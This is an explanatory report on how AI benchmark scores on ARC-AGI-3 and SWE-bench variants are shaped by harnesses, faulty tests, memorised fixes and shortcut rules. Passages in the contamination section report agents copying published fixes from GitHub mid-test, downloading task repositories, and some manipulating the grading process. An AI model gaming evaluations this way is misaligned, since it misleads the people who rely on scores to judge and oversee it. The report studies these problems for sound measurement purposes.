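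How much of the 92-point difference is due to the harness depends on whether the model or the harness is changed first. Changing the model first raises the score from 7.8% to 62.7%, a gain of 55 points, and changing the harness then adds 37. If the harness is changed first, and Sol's score triples on the semi-private games as it did on the public ones, it would reach about 23%. The harness would then add only 15 points and the model the other 77. The stronger model appears to gain more from the better harness, so no single split is correct.

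The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar comparison from July, between Sol's score of 38.3% and the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The two models ran in different harnesses and played different games, Sol the public set and Opus 5 the semi-private set.

We can't easily correct for differences in difficulty between the sets of games, because ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of how hard the public games are. *ARC-AGI-3* describes them as easier than the hidden ones, while the current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set. Sol's scores in the official harness, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the earlier account better. Either way, the July figures don't show which model was better at the games.

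### One interface for all, or each model as people use it

ARC Prize prefers to give every model the same minimal interface, so that differences in score come from the models and not from their makers' engineering. It expects a future general intelligence to solve the games under these conditions, deciding for itself what to write down. The foundation compares its test to a person walking into a testing centre for the first time, without special preparation or outside tools.

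OpenAI wants benchmarks to test models with the settings people use. It trains its models to reason privately and keep that reasoning as a conversation continues, and ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex work the same way. On this view, the Standard harness measures how well a model performs when it loses its earlier reasoning, which its users would not normally encounter. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but its experiment supports the claim that this loss affects the score.

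Astra's 62.7% measures how well it plays when its own visible notes have to serve as its memory. This matters to someone who wants to know how well a model can organise its own work with little help. The 99.9% measures how well the same model plays with OpenAI's memory features, which is closer to what a customer would want to know. Neither figure measures the model alone, because even a minimal harness determines what the model sees and keeps.

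A shared interface may not be equally hard on everyone. A model whose reasoning is mostly hidden loses more than one that writes out its reasoning in each reply. The comparison with people is also uneven, because they remember why they made their earlier moves. ARC Prize's policy is to test people and machines by the same procedure as far as possible, and the Provider Adapter seems closer to that aim than the Standard harness in this respect.

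The adapter can also be unfair, because companies' memory features differ and one model may outscore another because its maker's software summarises long conversations better. François Chollet accepted this trade-off in his reply to OpenAI. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize has since committed to reporting the two harnesses' results separately, with a label for each.

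This rule may become harder to apply as companies absorb more of the harness into their products. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas will be absorbed this way, and gives the example of prompting a model to reason step by step, which began as an outside technique and later became part of OpenAI's o1. ARC Prize also can't see whether a model uses tools behind the company's interface, so even the Standard harness does not completely separate the model from the software around it.

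### Harnesses built for the games

Some harnesses also give the model tools for playing. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. A team at Duke University built one that lets a model search its record of past moves and grids by writing and running Python code, so it doesn't have to reread the whole record.

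On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with Duke's harness. On another game, bp35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes from this that reading grids as text is not what holds models back. That is convincing for tr87, which the model solved in that format.

The second is that harnesses built around known games don't carry over to new ones. But the Duke harness apparently did carry over to tr87, which was not one of the three games the researchers had worked with. It failed on another new game, which was also among the hardest for people. Two games are too few to show how often such a harness would help on new ones.

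Later work suggests that simple tools may be enough. The company Tufa Labs won the first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize with a similar harness around Qwen 3.6 27B, a small open model. ARC Prize reports that the team found hand-made tools harmful and credited its gains to better models and to showing the game as pictures as well as text. The benchmark also leaves open how to show the game. The options listed in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness* (2026) include images, grids of symbols, summaries of objects and descriptions of what changed.

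ARC Prize excludes specialised harnesses from its official scores because it doesn't want to measure the intelligence of the people who built them. That objection is weaker when the system builds its own tools. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) reports clear benefits on the public games when a system automatically revised its own memory, skills and tools.

Astra did something similar when ARC Prize ran it in PRO-LONG, an outside harness that let it execute code. In tu93, the maze with guards and patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat, predict the patrols, and check its predictions against the game. People had supplied the environment for running code, but Astra wrote the game-specific software itself. ARC Prize attributes such results to both the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had neither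 a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

### Coding harnesses and SWE-Bench Pro V2

The harness makes much less difference in recent results on SWE-bench tasks. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models on the 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2 in three harnesses. One of them, the shell-only mini-swe-agent, stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files and have no such limit.

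| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 points |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 points |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 points |

For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of the six comparisons between harnesses was statistically significant, the gap of 1.7 points, or 11 tasks, between Kimi K3's scores with Pi and OpenCode. Part of that gap may be accidental, because both harnesses supplied a different version of a program called Node from the one the grader used, which caused some runs to crash during grading. Kimi K3 lost five tasks this way with Pi and two with OpenCode, which may explain three of the 11 tasks.

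Inkling, the weakest of the three models, was more sensitive to the harness. On the 51 hard tasks, it solved 32 with OpenCode and 21 with Pi, while GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 with every harness.

Dan and colleagues also estimated that the task explained 32% of the variation between passes and failures, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. Most of the rest was unexplained variation between individual runs. The small share for the harness applies to these three models and harnesses, and two of the models had little room to improve. SWE-agent's tools made a much larger difference to GPT-4 Turbo in 2024.

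The harness affected the amount of computation more than the score. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with Pi and 2.6 million with mini-swe-agent, though its scores were close. GLM-5.3 used about the same number with all three harnesses, so the difference also depends on the model.

These coding harnesses differ mainly in their tools, while the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses differ in what the model remembers. Memory loss would probably do less damage on a coding task, because an agent that forgets why it edited a file can reopen the file, reread the bug report and rerun the tests. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the rules a player has worked out are recorded only if the player writes them down.

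## Faulty tasks and tests in SWE-bench

A SWE-bench score is only as reliable as the hidden tests behind it. Developers wrote these tests to check one particular change, not to grade every possible solution. As a result, a test may reject a correct repair that differs from the developers' own in some unimportant way, which makes scores too low, or accept a wrong or incomplete repair, which makes scores too high.

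### Tests that reject correct repairs

In the task pylint-4551, a user reports that pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes, ignores type hints (notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds). The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`. The bug report doesn't mention this function, but the hidden tests import it by name. A solver who fixes the diagrams without creating a function of that name gets an import error before any test in the file can run.

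The task sympy-18199 has a different fault. SymPy, a mathematics library, has a function called `nthroot_mod`, which finds the values of x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the bug report, the function misses the answer x = 0 when a is a multiple of p, such as when a = 289 and p = 17. The developers' pull request fixed this and two other issues, and made the function work when p is not prime. The tests cover all three issues, but the task description covers only the first. OpenAI found that models often fixed the reported bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

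### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

Both examples come from the audit that OpenAI published in February 2026, when it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every problem they reported.

The reviewers found serious faults in at least 82 of the 138 tasks they audited (59.4%). In 49 of them, the tests required a particular implementation, as in pylint-4551. In 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the task description didn't mention, as in sympy-18199. The other seven had various faults. The audit did not cover the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably, so if the reviewers were right, at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) are flawed.

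A system that solved every other task and failed all 82 flawed ones would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so flawed tasks could explain much of the slowdown in progress. The unconfirmed 93.9% from spring 2026 is well above that limit, and corresponds to about 30 failures. Even if every failure was on a flawed task, the system must have passed at least about 50 flawed tasks:

82 − (1 − 0.939) × 500 = 82 − 30.5 ≈ 51

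One explanation is that many flawed tasks are difficult rather than impossible. A strict test rejects some correct fixes but accepts any that happen to meet its requirements. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) used two language models to compare each task's description with its tests, and flagged the task if both judged that a reasonable, correct fix could fail. The 30 best public submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others.

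Models may also make the same choices as the developers. On four tasks that human reviewers had considered fine, both of Aggarwal and Hu's judges objected that the tests required an arbitrary detail, such as a particular list order. Nearly all the top submissions passed these tasks anyway. A better model might infer more of these details from the surrounding code.

Models may also have known or found the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and there was evidence that it remembered some fixes from training. Passing 51 of 82 flawed tasks would be 62%, twice the average in Aggarwal and Hu's study. A higher pass rate doesn't prove memorisation, because the two sets of faulty tasks differ and the newer system was probably more capable. Some of the 82 tasks may also be fairer than the reviewers thought.

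### Why other estimates were lower

In June 2025, Brand and Denain estimated in a report for Epoch AI that only 5 to 10% of SWE-bench Verified was faulty. They found 85 tasks that none of five leading submissions had solved, inspected 40 of them, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. If that rate held for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark would be invalid. If it also held for tasks that only one or two submissions had solved, the total would be 10%.

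The main disagreement with OpenAI is over how many of the difficult tasks are faulty. If 35% of OpenAI's 138 tasks were invalid, the total would be 48, or just under 10% of the benchmark. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 35% and 59.4%, because the 95% interval for 35% of a sample of 40 is roughly 22% to 50%. Brand and Denain were not especially lenient, since they counted a task as invalid because its report mentioned only negative hours but its tests also covered negative minutes. OpenAI's figure is probably higher partly because at least six people looked for faults in each task. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

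By contrast, a small check by METR (2026) suggests that few patches that fail the tests are valid. Maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and found valid ones for only one issue, or 3.7%. METR did not choose the patches at random, and even a random sample of 27 issues would be compatible with a true rate as high as 18%.

METR also asked whether maintainers would merge a patch, a stricter standard than whether it fixes the bug. A test that could reject a correct repair does so only when a system writes one, and many failed patches are simply wrong. METR's result therefore can't be used to estimate how many tests are faulty, although it does suggest that the tests rejected many patches correctly.

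Aggarwal and Hu tried to measure both on a larger scale. They had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, review all 500 tasks, and the pair flagged 117 (23%). On separate tasks with known answers, the pair had caught 89% of the tasks with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. But these validation tasks were clear cases, so the models may be less accurate on borderline ones.

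They then had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen only the unstated requirements in the flagged tests and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. For example, one Django task asks for a fix to a date field that crashes when someone enters an enormous year. Its test requires the exact result `0-0-0`, which the bug report doesn't mention. A patch that returned the submitted values would prevent the crash but fail the original test.

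With the loosened tests, 61% of the patches passed. Any weaker test lets more patches through, so Aggarwal and Hu also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. On those tests, 29% of failed patches then passed, mostly on five tasks. The flagged tests therefore seem to reject many more good patches than ordinary tests do, but 61% is an upper limit, because some of the newly accepted patches may be wrong in the part the looser test no longer checks. Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the judges, so the second step was not a fully independent check on the first.

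### The same problem in SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. By July 2026, the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI had audited Pro too. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts at them. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks twice. In one review, software agents ran tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task.

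The first review found 200 broken tasks (27.4%) and the second found 249 (34.1%), which OpenAI summarised as about 30%. The faults included overly strict tests, unstated requirements, misleading instructions, and tests so weak that incomplete work could pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro five months after making it.

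The score of 80.3% raises the same question as the 93.9% on Verified. The system failed about 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 that the first review called broken. Weak tests can explain some of these passes, because they make a task easier. But they were the main fault in only about 30 of the 200 tasks, so at least 26 of the passes were on tasks with other main faults.

### What the repair changed

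Dan and colleagues tried to keep the benchmark and fix it with SWE-Bench Pro V2, released in October 2026. They repaired 391 of the original 731 tasks and discarded 89. The other 251 received only the general improvements to the grading software.

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 | The test expects the name `Sample`, but the instructions lead to `Sample.app` |
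| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | The instructions specify one type of input and the test supplies another |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 | The text names the exact block of code to change |
| Tests are too weak | 1 | 33 | A cache that stores nothing can pass |
| Grading software or environment is faulty | 228 | 19 | A missing program stops a test from running, which counts as a failure |
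| Other | 15 | 6 | Rewording that fixes no fault |

Nearly half of the 480 affected tasks (66%) needed changes only to files used for grading, such as a script that ran a whole project's tests when a few would do, so 66% is not the share of tasks that were unfair. Counting only unstated requirements, contradictions and weak tests gives 190 tasks, or 26%. This is close to the lower of OpenAI's two figures, although the two teams may not have picked the same tasks.

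When the engineers revised a task's instructions, they had to state any behaviour that the reference patch added and a hidden test checked, but not how to program it. They didn't change a test to match faulty instructions, and they generally discarded a task if its test was faulty. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, then wrote a solution from the revised instructions. Dan and colleagues kept a revision only if this solution passed the hidden tests.

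The `Sample.app` task shows how correcting a task's instructions can raise scores. The task is to write a tool that lists the applications on a Mac. When an application's name is unreadable, the tool should use the name of its folder, and the test passes only if the ending `.app` is removed. The original instructions didn't mention this requirement, and no system tested on the old version solved the task. After the engineers added it, all five systems in the comparison solved the task.

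Other repairs stopped correct solutions from being marked as failures. In one task, a correct solution had to update an example settings file that the hidden tests also changed. The old grading software couldn't apply its own changes on top of the solver's, so it recorded a failure. Such conflicts caused 44 failed runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 on the old version and none on the new one.

The top score on V2, 99.4%, can't be compared directly with the earlier 80.3% because the models are newer, the grading is fairer, and some instructions now state details that a solver previously had to guess. The new results do show that the remaining tasks are solvable, since frontier systems solved each of the 642 at least once. Dan and colleagues also confirmed that, on every task, the reference patch passes and an empty patch fails.

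Differences between models are easier to see on the 51 hard tasks in V2 than on the full set. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra performed about equally on the other 591 tasks, but Astra solved 46 of the hard ones and Gemini solved 30. A task counted as hard if at least two of five model families had failed it. After choosing the 51 tasks, the engineers edited the instructions for 39 of them, so unclear instructions may have caused some of the original failures.

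Other groups have removed faulty tasks from Pro in their own ways. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *One to More, More to One*, excluded 113 tasks, citing public reports of faults, and used the other 618 for their main analysis. They also report that their 27-billion-parameter model averaged 86.2% on V2. Because several versions are in use, a "SWE-Bench Pro" score means little unless the version is named.

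### Whether the repair favours the models that helped with it

Dan and colleagues found some of the faults by running Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on every task, each in two harnesses. A language model then judged whether each failure was the fault of the model or the task. This could give the two models an advantage, because this audit could catch a test that wrongly rejected solutions only if it rejected one of theirs. If a test wrongly rejected only Kimi K3's solution, V2 might still count that failure against Kimi K3.

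The possible effect is limited because the two final audits flagged 161 of the 200 faulty tasks by comparing the instructions with the tests and reference patches, without using failed runs. They flagged only the other 39 from failed runs alone. The engineers also reviewed every flag and rejected some.

The ranking doesn't suggest a large advantage for GPT-5.6 either. GPT-5.6 Sol came sixth on V2 and GPT-5.6 Terra ninth, both behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, whose failures this audit did not use. Opus 5 came first, but Claude Fable 5.1 solved only about two fewer tasks. The comparison between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 is weaker evidence, because two models from the same company may write similar solutions and benefit from the same repairs.

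The repair may still have given Opus 5 a small advantage. Opus 5 failed four tasks and Kimi K3 failed 16. If most of Kimi K3's failures were due to undiscovered faults, correcting them would raise its score to about the level of Opus 5's. Discarding tasks could also have favoured Opus 5, since Kimi K3 might have passed some that Opus 5 failed. Examining Kimi K3's 16 failures in the same way would take little work and would test fairly directly whether the repair favoured Opus 5.

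### Tests that accept wrong repairs

Weak tests let incorrect patches pass, so audits that start from failed runs are poorly suited to finding them. Researchers have to re-examine the passing patches instead. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, drawn from the top 30 submissions, and graded them again with stronger tests.

A language model first wrote tests for the code that the reference patch affected, especially lines that existing tests did not run. It then wrote plausible but deliberately wrong patches that passed the original tests, and added new tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the patches (19.8%). The top submission fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to fifth place.

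One inadequate test in SWE-bench involves Django's tool for opening a PostgreSQL database. The solver must pass the database password through an environment variable, which can hold only text. The reference patch converts the password to text first. The original test used only a text password, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. They would fail if someone entered the password as a number.

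It is debatable whether this makes them wrong. Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, and a developer might reasonably assume that passwords are text. Strengthening a test can therefore introduce the fault that other researchers are trying to remove. Yu and colleagues inspected their new tests for all 500 tasks, found that the tests for 53 tasks were too closely tied to the reference patch, and corrected them before calculating the main results. With those 53 tasks excluded, the new tests still rejected 1,683 patches, or 15%.

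Yu and colleagues report the 53 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is the share of tasks with problematic new tests, not the share of correct patches that those tests reject, which remains unknown. In a manual review of 100 rejected patches, 47 were classified as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes, but the review was meant to sort the errors, not to check whether each rejection was fair.

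Other studies have found fewer wrong passes. According to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), Aleithan and colleagues manually checked 251 patches from an early SWE-agent system and found that 12.75% had passed despite being wrong. Wang and colleagues found an average of 7.8% across three systems on SWE-bench Verified. UTBoost, an earlier test-writing method, rejected 105 of the 11,041 patches in Yu and colleagues' collection, or about 1%. These figures depend heavily on how hard the researchers looked and what they counted as wrong. The true rate for the top 30 submissions is probably well above 1%, but 20% may be too high.

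The two kinds of error push scores in opposite directions by similar amounts. In Aggarwal and Hu's study, counting every patch that passed the loosened tests would have raised each top-30 submission's score by 33 to 60 tasks, or 7 to 12 percentage points. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lowered scores by 14.6 points on average. A system's total could therefore be roughly right even though many individual grades are wrong. The ranking of systems is less reliable, since 28 of the 30 submissions changed rank in the first study and all 30 did in the second.

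### Publishing the audit with the score

Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" in the November article *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. Anyone who publishes a ranking would also have to report how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what they did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the ranking should give a separate score for that part.

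Ganhotra notes that OpenAI published the findings of its two audits but no list of the tasks it considered faulty. Other researchers can work out that a score of 93.9% implies about 50 passes on flawed tasks, but they can't identify those passes or look at how the system achieved them. They also can't recalculate old scores with the flawed tasks excluded.

Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on tasks in a command-line environment, already provides a working example. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit of version 2.0 in which the auditors reported each faulty task's type of fault, the evidence and, where possible, a proposed repair. The maintainers reviewed these reports and released the accepted repairs as version 2.1. Dan and colleagues have done something similar for SWE-Bench Pro by releasing the repaired tasks and each system's grade on every task.

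The proposal would take a lot of labour. Dan and colleagues' engineers spent 404 hours on their review, though automated judges like Aggarwal and Hu's could narrow down the tasks that people need to check. A published list of unstated requirements could also end up in training data and make the tasks easier for later models. This would do little extra harm to SWE-bench Verified, since its tests and reference patches are already public. The risk is greater for private tasks, so it might be better to publish only the totals and let an outside auditor see the details.

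Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported a score of 73.1% on its internal Expert-SWE test but did not disclose the tasks or how it had vetted them. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether that test has the faults OpenAI found in SWE-bench.

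## Correct answers reached by memory, lookup or shortcut

Even when a task and its test are sound, a system can pass without having solved the problem. On SWE-bench, it may reproduce the developers' fix from its training data or find it online during the test. On ARC, it may draw the right grid using a rule that happens to fit the examples but isn't the intended one. Researchers need different evidence to detect each of these.

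### Probing models for remembered fixes

A benchmark is contaminated when its tasks or answers appear in a model's training data. SWE-bench is especially exposed to this because its bug reports, fixes and release notes are public, and many companies train models on open-source code. OpenAI first noticed the problem in its own models. The hidden tests for one Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the bug report doesn't specify. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, and it allowed for the parameter in its solution.

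OpenAI then looked for contamination more systematically. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, it gave GPT-5 the task's ID, description, reference patch and tests, and had it question another model over 15 turns. GPT-5 could change its approach after each answer and write the opening words of the other model's reply. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. If the rating was "strong", a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much about the task.

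All three models that OpenAI questioned reproduced details of some tasks:

- GPT-5.2 received a task ID and part of a sentence about Django's login code, and produced the exact condition that the fix had added.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method changed by a fix to Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a comment from the code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only the ID of the Django task about usernames that end in a line break. It reproduced details of the bug report and the reference patch, including the line numbers.

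A model could hardly guess the wording of a comment or the line numbers of a change, so these models had almost certainly seen the material in training. OpenAI published examples but no count of affected tasks. It found that contamination was much rarer on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model produced a complete reference patch.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models recall SWE-bench Verified tasks. They revealed each bug report to a model piece by piece, without the code, and had human experts judge whether the replies contained details the model had not been given. Every model they tested showed clear signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled part of the actual patch or tests on more than 18%.

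### Whether recall raises the score

A model that can recite a fix on request may not use it when given the bug as an ordinary task. In *Cross-Context Verification*, Song (2026) tested this by having Claude Opus 4.6 attempt OpenAI's three examples and six other tasks five times each, in separate sessions. On the two Django examples, the model wrote the same patch every time, in about five seconds and without any analysis. The patches applied cleanly and passed the tests, although the model had not seen the code. On the Astropy example, it analysed the problem each time and its answers varied, so it had apparently worked out a fix.

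Writing a patch that fits unseen code suggests recall, because the model has to know the surrounding lines as well as the fix. Identical answers alone would be weak evidence, because both Django fixes are very short and a good programmer might also write the same line five times. Nine tasks are too few to show how often recall happens.

Chen and colleagues measured how disguising the code affected scores. They reworded the bug reports, rearranged the code within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. They also renamed files, functions and classes consistently, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. Software translated the agent's commands back to the original names, so the usual tests could still grade the result.

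| Model | Original code | Disguised code | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall) | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |

Renaming had the largest effect, by itself lowering the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the bug reports lowered them by two points at most. Agents also needed many more steps, mostly to find their way around the code. On one Django task, an agent took 217 steps instead of 37 and then submitted the same patch.

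Misleading names could make any code harder to work with, whether or not the model had seen it before. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that had appeared after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. Chen and colleagues concluded that the disguise removes familiarity and does not make the tasks harder. This is weak evidence, because a drop in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, and chance could hide a drop that small.

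Not all of the 6 to 14 point drop is undeserved credit, since a programmer who knows Django well would also slow down if someone renamed everything in it. The experiment could also understate the effect of memory, because a model might recognise a bug despite the changes and still remember the fix.

### Comparing benchmark tasks with similar bug fixes

Researchers have also tested recall by asking a model which file needs changing, without showing it the code. Song cites a study by Liang and colleagues in which models named the right file for up to 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but for at most 53% of tasks from other projects. The gap suggests memorisation, though the other projects may have been less familiar or harder to navigate. SWE-bench Verified also contains only tasks that reviewers judged clearly described.

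*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, October 2026) reports a more careful comparison. The researchers paired each task in a sample from SWE-bench Verified with a bug fix from the same project that wasn't in SWE-bench. The two fixes were similar in size and had been merged within a year of each other. The model got the project's name and the bug report, and could name up to three files. The researchers dropped any pair in which either report gave away the file, and one pair in which both fixes addressed the same issue. This left 100 of the original 199 pairs.

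GPT-4.1 succeeded on 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the matched fixes. The gap is 10 points, but the 95% interval runs from −3 to +23, so the result is compatible with no advantage at all or with a large one. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the gap was 7 points, with an interval from −7 to +21. Yang, Qin and colleagues call both results inconclusive. The width of such an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, so a 10-point gap would need about 170 pairs to exclude zero:

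100 × (13 / 10)² = 169

Even a clear gap would not prove memorisation, because the benchmark's bug reports may still be clearer than the others. Memorisation could also leave no gap, since the matched fixes are public and older than GPT-4.1's training cut-off, and the model may have seen both sets. GPT-4.1's 61% on the matched fixes also casts doubt on Chen and colleagues' figure of 65%, which appears to count naming the right file as a sign of recall, even though a model can often do that for fixes outside the benchmark.

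In a second test, the models had to reproduce the main lines of each fix. The scoring program found exact matches in three of 168 answers, and it missed four of the five answers that human reviewers judged to be reproductions. Yang, Qin and colleagues therefore drew no conclusion about how often models reproduce fixes.

These results don't contradict OpenAI's, because a word-for-word quotation shows that a model has seen a text, even without a comparison group. It is still difficult to show how much having seen a task raised a model's score.

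### Finding the published fix during the test

An agent with internet access can sometimes look up a solution instead of remembering it. Yang, Qin and colleagues ran 40 web searches about 20 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and 35 searches returned a page linked to the task in the first ten results. In seven cases, the results led directly to the solution.

While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied the published fix word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of these tasks, so it could solve about two-thirds of them without the published fix. The other 114 account for 15.6 percentage points of its original score if the run covered all 731 tasks. The model may have failed some of those by chance, since an agent can fail a task that it solved on an earlier attempt.

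Another repaired edition, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, had a similar result. According to Dan and colleagues, blocking access to the answers turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and 15 failures into passes. Chance should change results in both directions, so most of the 186 passes probably depended on the leaked answers.

Agents differ in how often they look for answers. When it had open network access, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs, and downloaded the task's own repository in 25 of them. Some agents didn't need the network, because the test environments of SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro originally included later versions of the code that contained the fix. Dan and colleagues also caught some agents manipulating the grading process.

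In *SWE-Bench+* (2024), Aleithan and colleagues examined the SWE-bench Verified tasks that SWE-agent had solved with GPT-4. In 37 of these tasks, about a third, the bug report or the discussion below it already contained the solution. Excluding those passes would lower the score from 22.4% to 15.0%.

A copied fix shows little about whether a system could repair a new bug, because copying only works when a solution already exists. In ordinary work, it is still sensible to check whether someone has already fixed a bug or suggested how to fix it.

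### The right grid for the wrong reason

ARC puzzles have no published fix to copy, but a solver can reach the right grid by a rule the designers did not intend. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) studies this with ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in the ARC format with 480 test grids. Each puzzle is about one of 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside".

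Beger and colleagues asked three models to give both the answer grid and the rule that produced it. They sorted the rules by hand into those that matched the rule the designers intended, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that didn't fit. One puzzle requires the solver to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead ranked the shapes by size, broke ties by colour code number, and removed the first two. This rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

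In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude Sonnet 4 took the colours that appeared least often, sorted them by code number and chose the second smallest, which happened to be right. The code numbers are arbitrary labels used to write the colours as text, so a person looking at the picture would not think of this rule.

The models in the table could use Python. The people saw the puzzles only as images, and their rules come from an earlier study.

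| Solver | Correct grids, text | Correct grids, images | Intended rule, images | Correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% | About 27% (text) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% | About 27% (text) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 14.4% | About 19% (text) |
| People | – | 73.0% | – | About 7% (images) |

When the tasks were presented as text, o3 gave slightly more correct answers than people, but it was more likely to reach them by an unintended rule. When they were presented as images, the models understood more than their scores showed. Gemini 2.5 Pro stated the intended rule for 23.5% of the tasks but produced the right grid for only 5.8%. Beger and colleagues found that the models often misjudged the size of a grid from its picture.

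Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers, so people's true share of unintended rules could be well above 7%. They acknowledge that people might use similar shortcuts if they saw rows of numbers instead of pictures. The rule a model states may not be the one it used, although the stated rule matched the model's answer in over 90% of the cases they checked. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

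An unusual rule is a problem mainly if it fails on other grids. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *ConceptARC at Scale*, using 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the openly available models they tested, got 63.48% of the grids right. Every model got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

Either shortcuts or occasional errors could explain this. A model that had learned the right rule but got one grid in ten wrong would complete all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Mondorf and colleagues also found that puzzles involving the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, had similar internal representations in the models even when the puzzles' rules were very different. This suggests that the models had learned some general ideas as well as tricks for particular puzzles.

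### Familiarity with ARC

Models can also benefit from having seen many ARC puzzles, even if they have never seen the ones in the test. ARC Prize found a sign of this when it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained only grids of numbers and did not mention ARC or colours, yet the model's reasoning included the phrase "Target is Green (3)". In ARC's usual colour scheme 3 is green, so the model had evidently learned the scheme in training.

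*ARC Prize 2025* uses the term "knowledge overfitting" for the benefit models can get when the public puzzles are too similar to the hidden ones. ARC Prize believes this has helped models on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but doesn't know by how much or whether companies did it deliberately.

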